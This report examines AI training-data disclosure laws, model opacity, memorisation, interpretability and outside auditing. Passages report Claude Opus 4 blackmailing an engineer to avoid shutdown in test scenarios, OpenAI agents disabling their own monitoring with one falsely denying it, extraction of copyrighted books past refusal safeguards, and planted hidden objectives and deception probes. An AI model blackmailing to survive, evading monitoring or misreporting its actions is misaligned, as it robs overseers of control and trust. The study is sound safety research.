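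On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. On the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

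Bernal treated the summaries in xAI's speech claim as information for customers, which American states may require more easily than other statements. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use facts about datasets to evaluate a model, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, since evidence might later show that high-level summaries do little for consumers. He found the vagueness claim unlikely to succeed because the law lists what a summary must contain.

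xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Much depends on the answer. xAI has already published a summary that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. If that summary is sufficient, the law costs xAI little. If California can demand more, the company's complaint becomes stronger, but no court has yet decided how much the state can demand.

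So far developers have published little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI says that the datasets contain trillions of tokens, that some of the data may be personal or under copyright, and that users can keep their content out of training. It names no dataset and describes its sources in almost the same words that scored 0 in the index. It also says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although it had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The date may refer only to systems the law covers, but a reader cannot tell. Anthropic's first filing was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

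### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has issued a form for it. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". The form requires less detail about licensed data, where the case for commercial secrecy is stronger, than about public sources. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The duty had little visible effect at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their data, far less detailed than the form requires.

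OpenAI has since filled it in. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model in seven pages. The table compares this summary with OpenAI's California filing.

| Question | California filing, all OpenAI systems | EU filing, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | Trillions of tokens across all media | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, and more than 1 billion images |
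| Which public datasets? | None named | Common Crawl by name, others by general type |
| Which websites did it crawl? | No answer | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Did it buy licences from copyright holders? | It has access to partners' data | Neither "yes" nor "no": OpenAI ticked "other" and described broad partnerships |
| Did users' data go into training? | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, with an opt-out |
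| Which models generated synthetic data? | None named | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
| When did collection begin? | About 2018 | About March 2013 for crawled data |

The EU filing is more informative. A researcher can learn from it that GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on the outputs of three earlier models, and so may have picked up some of their faults. But the size bands are so wide that Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens and a dataset ten times as large would both fall under "more than 10 trillion". The two starting dates also don't match, and OpenAI, which was founded in 2015, cannot have collected pages itself in 2013. The pages may come from an older archive, but the filing doesn't explain the date. An illustrator who wants to know whether OpenAI crawled a particular gallery site can't find out from the filing, because the company answered a question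 about domain names with categories.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for developers' EU summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the version they used. Common Crawl publishes a new collection periodically, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a model may have been trained on. The lab found 39 summaries, some only by accident because they were so hard to find. It graded 38 of them, mostly giving C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness.

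The lab wants much more detail than developers have given, and its grades reflect its own reading of the Act. But the form asks for domain names, so their absence is not a matter of interpretation. The approach of enforcement seems to have led developers to publish more documents than existed in late 2025, but these contain little of the detail a copyright holder would need.

### What publication can change

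Even a complete list of websites might not help the illustrator much. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people too easily assume that whoever can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold its makers to account. Publishing information changes little if readers can't interpret it or if nobody can make the company act on it. It can even help the company, which may bury an important fact among thousands of trivial ones, or tell dissatisfied customers that they could have read the documents and gone elsewhere.

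The index supplies some evidence for this. Every edition has included Meta's score, yet the company disclosed so much less in 2025 that it lost 29 points in a year, half its score. Bad publicity was evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that most people do not need to read the documents, because specialists can do it for them. The AI Accountability Lab has taken its findings to the AI Office, which can fine developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief to the appeals court, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large companies control what anyone can find out about these systems and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly. Without public documents, outside specialists would have much less to examine and would not know what to ask for.

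A disclosure can also be useful to someone with no expertise if it gives them a way to act. Because OpenAI names GPTBot, a website owner can block it with two lines in a text file, without understanding anything about training. This does not remove pages that OpenAI has already collected, and the owner has to trust OpenAI to honour the block. The crawler's name has probably still been more useful to website owners than the rest of the summary. Publishing domain names and Common Crawl versions would similarly be more useful than general statements about "diverse" data, because a copyright holder could check these details and use them in a claim.

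Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole arrangement of technology, staff and institutions around a system, as well as its code and data. They did not conclude that companies should keep their systems secret. Their distinction between seeing and understanding applies to developers too, since OpenAI could not tell from even a full list of websites what GPT-6 Astra learned from them.

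## What it means to understand a trained model, and how far developers do

Whether an AI model is opaque depends on the person as well as the model. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept its output. The lender's one-number model is opaque to an applicant who does not know that the threshold is 25, but not to the analyst who ran the training. If the lender starts printing the threshold in its refusal letters, the model stops being opaque to applicants, although nothing in it has changed.

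Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, could never know all its relevant elements. He had in mind computer simulations, which perform too many steps too quickly for any person or group to check. Similarly, the developer of a large language model can record the billions of multiplications behind an answer, but no person or group could work through the record. Division of labour causes a milder kind of ignorance. One team gathers the data, another writes the training code and another tests the result, so no employee knows everything the staff know between them, but they can fix that by talking to each other.

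Even a reader with unlimited patience might learn little from such a record. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in the resulting "mountain of computer tape". Someone would still have to work out which patterns in the molecules correspond to temperature, and a reader of a model's weights would likewise have to work out what the patterns in them correspond to.

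Understanding a model means knowing enough about it to answer a particular question correctly, and how much is enough depends on the question. To find out whether a model could have learned about last month's election, a person needs only the date when the developer stopped collecting data. To find out why the model recommended one medicine over another, they might need to know a great deal about its internal workings. A developer may therefore understand its model well enough for some purposes but not for others.

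### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to read them. Finally, the way machine learning works and the scale at which it operates can prevent even a skilled reader with full access from understanding the system.

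Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. If the lender publishes its program, an applicant who can't read code still needs an expert to explain it. Even experts can help much less when the obstacle is complexity. When Meta publishes a model's weights, outside engineers have the same file as the company, but none of them can tell why the model gave a certain answer just by reading it.

It is easy to mistake secrecy for complexity, and companies can benefit from the confusion. A firm may say a decision is too complex to explain when it came from a simple rule that the firm prefers to keep secret. Twitter's multiplier for paying subscribers was a simple, secret rule of this kind, and once Twitter published the code, anyone who could read it could understand the rule.

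### Four things to know about a model

Even people who have a model's weights and the skill to study them may know only some of four things: what the model does, what internal mechanism produces that behaviour, which data it learned the behaviour from, and what it would do in new conditions. The table applies these four kinds of knowledge to the lender's model and to a language model that may have memorised a book.

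| Kind of knowledge | The lender's model | A language model and a book |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does it refuse someone who earns 20? | Does it reproduce the text on request? |
| Mechanism | What calculation leads to the refusal? | How do the weights produce the text? |
| Origin | Which records put the threshold at 25? | Did the text come from a copy of the book or from quotations elsewhere? |
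| New conditions | How many of the people it accepts would repay in a recession? | Could someone obtain the text with a request that nobody has tried? |

The lender can answer the first three questions about its own model in minutes. The recession question is harder because the answer depends on future borrowers as well as the threshold.

### Whether a model contains a given book

All four questions are hard to answer for a language model. Nobody can search the weights for a sentence as they would search a document. The Munich judges inferred from a chatbot's answers that nine songs were in the weights, and computer scientists have since measured memorisation across whole books.

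Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that spread through file sharing and that Meta and others used as training data. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. For overlapping passages of 100 tokens, they calculated how likely each model was to continue the first half with the exact wording of the second.

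They counted the second half as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This is a strict test because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, as with the Munich lyrics, so a model passes only if it gives each correct token a probability of at least about 87 per cent on average. The researchers checked the threshold on books that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama models, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. The probability of every other passage was less than a trillionth of the threshold.

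The next table shows results for three models whose developers all used Books3. Each figure is the percentage of a book's text that falls in continuations the model would produce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability of 1% or more | The same, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more |
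|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 43.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 4.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the entire Harry Potter novel. Books3 contained both that novel and Kadrey's book, so a list of the training data would not have shown which one the model memorised. Popular books appear in many places online, which probably explains part of the difference, but Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons are not fully understood. Larger models do not always memorise more of a book. Pythia is much smaller than the two Llama models, yet at the 50 per cent level it had memorised more of Kadrey's book than they had.

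Developers often measure memorisation as an average over random passages. For Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, the average is about 0.6 per cent, but the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer that computed only the average would have a correct and reassuring figure but would not know that the model had memorised nearly the whole novel.

Finding a passage from a book in a model also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that book. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues found that it could reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. Long passages that appear only in the book would be much better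 evidence.

Commercial systems are harder to examine because their developers withhold the probabilities from outsiders and train the models to refuse some requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. They compared the output with the real book and counted only long, nearly identical stretches. For the same Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, whereas the researchers had to get around safeguards in the other two. The novel was an extreme case. Most of the researchers' experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10 per cent of the text or less.

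The four figures can't be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which makes its result especially hard to interpret. Its weights may contain only that chapter or the whole novel. The researchers learned what the deployed system did in their tests, but only OpenAI could have measured what the trained model would produce without the refusals, and it would have had to think of checking that particular book.

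### What interpretability can explain

A developer can also observe and alter a model's internal activity, which gives the developer a chance to learn how the model works. Interpretability researchers try to do this, and they acknowledge that they have far to go. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page that collects the company's interpretability research, opens by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

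One common method tries to break the activity into meaningful parts. Researchers record the list of values h that a model computes at some point in a text. They then train a second, simpler network to rewrite the list as a sum:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at this point in the text. There may be millions of features, but the second network learns to use only a few at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strong. One feature might be strong whenever a text is about Texas. To test the label, they change the feature's strength by hand and check whether the model's output changes as they predicted.

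Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". They replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence of a mechanism because the researchers changed a specific step and got the result their explanation implied.

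Researchers also found that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its training data contains many explanations like that, so it could produce one regardless of how it had computed the answer.

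Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation covered a single prompt and left out part of the model's activity. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements.

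Both companies have since turned away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, since the company needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened and to catch more of it during training and use. Still, the change means that neither team expects a complete explanation soon enough to depend on it.

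Some of the practical tools explain very little. A probe, for instance, is a formula that detects a type of activity. Suppose a model had only two internal values, which average (1, 4) when it answers honestly and (3, 2) when it deceives. Researchers can take the difference between the averages, (2, −2), as the probe's weights:

score = 2 × first value − 2 × second value

The honest average scores −6 and the deceptive average scores 2, so any score above the midpoint of −2 raises an alarm. Activity of (3, 1) scores 4, so it would raise one. The alarm means that the activity resembles past deception, but it doesn't show what the model is computing or why. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar settings better than probes built on features did, even though the feature-based probes explain more.

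Interpretability has helped investigators find an objective that colleagues had planted in a model. Developers can now explain some individual answers, detect some kinds of activity and test some guesses about causes, but they cannot take an arbitrary answer from a leading model and fully explain how the weights produced it.

### What developers learn from training experiments

Developers learn much of what they know about their models by changing the training and testing the result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example from Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: the training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, some other part of the training had encouraged it, or the safety training had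 gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text.

They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the test put it in charge of an email account. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

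The researchers then compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent. They matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth of the size, in which the model only advised users facing ethical dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit.

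These experiments showed Anthropic which changes to the training data alter behaviour, and by how much. Training on examples similar to the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so a developer that looked only at the test score would have misjudged the model.

Kutasov and colleagues also write that they don't fully understand why documents about Claude's intended character work better than the same material in the form of conversations, and that they are unsure which qualities of a fictional story about a well-behaved AI make it effective. These gaps, they write, limit their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings. Lindsey is more pessimistic in the December update, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are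 compatible, since the earlier experiments found some methods that carried over and others that did not. But nobody at Anthropic appears to have a theory that would predict, before an experiment is run, which methods will carry over.

OpenAI had the same difficulty after two incidents in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while carrying out a repair. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent removed the connection to a monitoring system while moving a program to a new version, then falsely told the user it had not. OpenAI, whose models had hacked into the company Hugging Face earlier that year, suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying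 explanation".

OpenAI could date these cases, identify the instructions involved and describe how the agents had interpreted them. But it did not know what in the models or their training led the agents to interpret ordinary instructions this way, or when they would do it again.

Such investigations may become harder for developers as models improve. They often rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

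### Training code that AI systems write

Developers once understood at least the training code well, because their own staff wrote it. AI systems now write much of it, and some also choose the training methods.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour, then tried to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start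 from didn't improve the results.

Unlike a model's weights, an agent's training code consists of instructions that an engineer can read. In Humphreys's terms, the code is opaque to staff who have not studied it, but not essentially opaque. The main obstacle to understanding it is time. In the eight hours that a researcher had, one agent could complete about 16 half-hour training runs, and a company can run many agents at once. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose problems in which a benchmark determines whether a method works. A company can therefore adopt a method that nobody understands, although someone who did understand it might see a weakness that the benchmark misses.

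Staff can't safely rely on an agent's summary of its own work either. Anyone who believed the OpenAI agent would have thought the monitoring connection was still in place. But OpenAI discovered the change, so checks on such work can succeed. AI systems can help with those checks by writing tests, explaining unfamiliar code and reviewing one another's changes.

The training data raises the same problem. In Anthropic's advice experiment, Claude drafted the dilemmas, answered them and rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The most important step was therefore Claude's revision of its own answers, and the dataset was so large that staff could realistically read only samples of it.

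Public evidence doesn't show how closely developers' staff read the code their agents produce. They probably still know what a training run is for, broadly which data it uses and how they will judge the result. They are less likely to know every detail of how the code works, though this was also true of large software projects before AI wrote any of their code. But there may now be parts of the code that no person has ever understood.

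### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

Some philosophers argue that people can justifiably rely on a model without any of this insight. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium for mood disorders with little idea of its mechanism. They had good evidence that the drugs worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible but wrong theories about mechanisms. London concludes that for a medical AI system, careful testing for a specific task matters more than explainability.

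Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that opening up a model doesn't by itself justify trust in its results, because people would then need a reason to trust whatever they used to interpret it. They say trust should depend on whether the process usually gives correct results. Evidence of this includes tests against known answers, checks that small changes don't upset the results, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, since that also depends on the patient's values.

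The argument has force, and a simple calculation shows how much testing can establish. If a model made a serious error in 0.1 per cent of cases, the chance that it would get through 3,000 independent tests without one would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

So a hospital that sees no serious errors in 3,000 tests has fairly good grounds to think that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent, even if it knows nothing about the weights. But the calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on, and the main objection to London's view concerns this assumption.

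*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. More tests on the same kind of records would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers found the problem because the model consisted of rules that people could read. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody could see.

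London's supporters can fairly answer that the hospital records tested the wrong task. The records showed how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if the model decided who got care. A proper clinical trial would have revealed the difference, but only after exposing patients to the error. Some knowledge of the mechanism or the data can reveal the problem earlier and suggest which conditions to test.

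Reliability is therefore a good basis for trust when a model has a narrow task, conditions stay fairly stable and people soon learn whether each answer was right. A system that reads X-rays for one disease may meet all three conditions. A general-purpose agent that writes code, sends messages and uses unfamiliar tools meets none of them consistently. Anthropic's experiments also show that good results on one set of tests may not carry over to another. Interpretability can't yet explain enough to make up for these limits, so developers have to test under a wider range of conditions, monitor models in use and limit what agents can do where nobody has tested them.

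Anyone who trusts a model because of its track record needs to see that record. A hospital that can't inspect a vendor's model would need to see how the model performed on patients like its own, including where it failed. The vendor would also have to tell the hospital whenever the model changed.

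## What outsiders can find out with different kinds of access

A hospital that receives a vendor's test results has to trust them unless it can run its own checks. What outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see and do, and on their own data and computing power.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four kinds. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gives each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole trained model, so the outsider can examine the weights, record the activity they produce and train the model further to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, code, documents, logs and the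 results of the developer's own tests.

The lender's model, which approves people who earn more than 25 thousand a year, makes the differences easy to see.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What they could learn about the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | It refuses someone who earns 20 |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well | That applicant fell short by 5 |
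| White-box | The whole trained model | The threshold is 25 |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, staff | The threshold depends on one borrower who earned 20 and did not repay |

Because this model has only one weight, an outsider could also find the threshold by trying different incomes. Nobody can recover all the weights of a large language model by trying different inputs. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, so a person may be able to read the training data without being able to run the model, or the reverse.

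Outsiders can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which outsiders submit analyses, the developer's computers run them on the model, and the outsiders receive only the results. This answers part of the trade secret objection, but the developer would have to screen the requests because some results would allow a recipient to reconstruct the weights.

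### What outputs alone can settle

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a lender's model approves men and women at different rates. That is a question about outputs, and black-box access is enough to answer it if the outsider has enough cases. With n cases from each group and approval rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

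For a margin of 5 percentage points, the outsider needs 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 770, cases per group. If the outsider then found a gap of 12 points, the true gap would probably be between 7 and 17. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, about 3,070 per group. With only 100 per group, the margin is almost 14 points, and the outsider could easily miss a serious difference. Seeing the weights would not help much here, because the outsider would still have too few applicants.

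The gap might exist because women earn less than men in that market, or because the model reacts to sex directly. An outsider who can choose the inputs can test the second possibility by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the answer changes, sex made the difference for that application.

An AI system can now do much of this work. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a trial of stroke patients to predict death or disability. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, for example by lowering the predicted risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query the models for predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models,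 and a typical audit took 16 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but the researchers had written it knowing which kinds to look for.

Liu and Yang also ran audits of two of the unaltered models, both neural networks, with the weights available. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write a formula that imitates each model and measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions the formula reproduced. The result was 95.1 per cent with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them.

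The auditor also raised many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those described something in the model that was too small to count, while 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. The unaltered models yielded 601 surprising relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes, but only 11 per cent of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of pairs picked at random. An outsider can therefore describe a model accurately and still learn little about the patients, because the model may have learned noise.

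These models had only 25 inputs each. A language model accepts almost any text, so an auditor can try only a tiny share of what users might write.

### How access, data and computing power trade off

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can make up for a lack of another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many weights the probe had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

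A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of values into another. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. It then received the model's raw score or token probabilities, and after that the values from the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

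| Audit task | Models tested | Queries | Weights in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot answers that the developer falsified | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Spot a language model's lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

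Seeing inside the model made little difference to estimates of the gap between groups, cutting the average error by one to three percentage points. More queries cut it by four to ten points when the probe had at least 10,000 weights, and a larger probe cut it by two to ten, depending on the number of queries. Much as the lender's case would suggest, Goyal and colleagues explain that seeing inside adds little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information.

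The result was almost the opposite for falsified answers. The auditor asked about one input, and a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to another. The developer chose a substitute input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked normal.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. If two falsified answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the falsified answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one falsified and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that always scores falsified answers higher gets 1, and one that scores answers at random gets about 0.5.

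With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A bare "refuse" does not show which application it belongs to. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these raised the AUROC to about 0.69, better than guessing but well short of reliable.

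A developer that falsifies answers could also falsify the model's internal values. Goyal and colleagues reply that faking several layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer. In their experiment, the auditor saw only what the developer reported. In practice, an outsider could collect decision letters from real applicants and compare them with the developer's answers for the same applications, which would expose some falsification without access to the model's internals.

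The lie detection task used four open-weight language models and a public collection of their conversations. Each model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had no access to the instructions. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 conversations, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

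On average, a small amount of internal access helped more on this task than having thirty times as much data, but results varied by model. Probes using only the text of the replies reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A rule about access that suited one of these models might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

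The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, or a model misdescribing itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made results on the new kinds worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

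If lies are rare, most of the alarms from a probe with an AUROC of even 0.98 could be false. Such a probe might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies with 10 lies, it would catch 9 lies and flag about 500 honest replies, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It could still help people choose which replies to read.

The figures are a minimum, because another auditing method might do better with the same resources. Two of the three tasks also used very small models. But the results give good reason to doubt any rule that prescribes one level of access for every audit. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators instead specify the access, data and computing power each kind of audit needs.

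### Searches for planted behaviour

The lie detectors were designed to find a specific behaviour, but an outsider often does not know what to look for. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, teams found the objective using access to the weights and training data, while the team that could only query the model did not find it.

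The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and it was only one team, though the result is often cited in favour of white-box access. A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, suggests that both kinds of access mattered. AI agents played the same game. An agent working alone found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 per cent. To win, the agents needed both interpretability tools, which require the weights, and a search engine for the training data, which does not.

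*AuditBench* tested access on a much larger scale. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

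With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. The tools that used internal activity did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the rate by more than 2.1 points.

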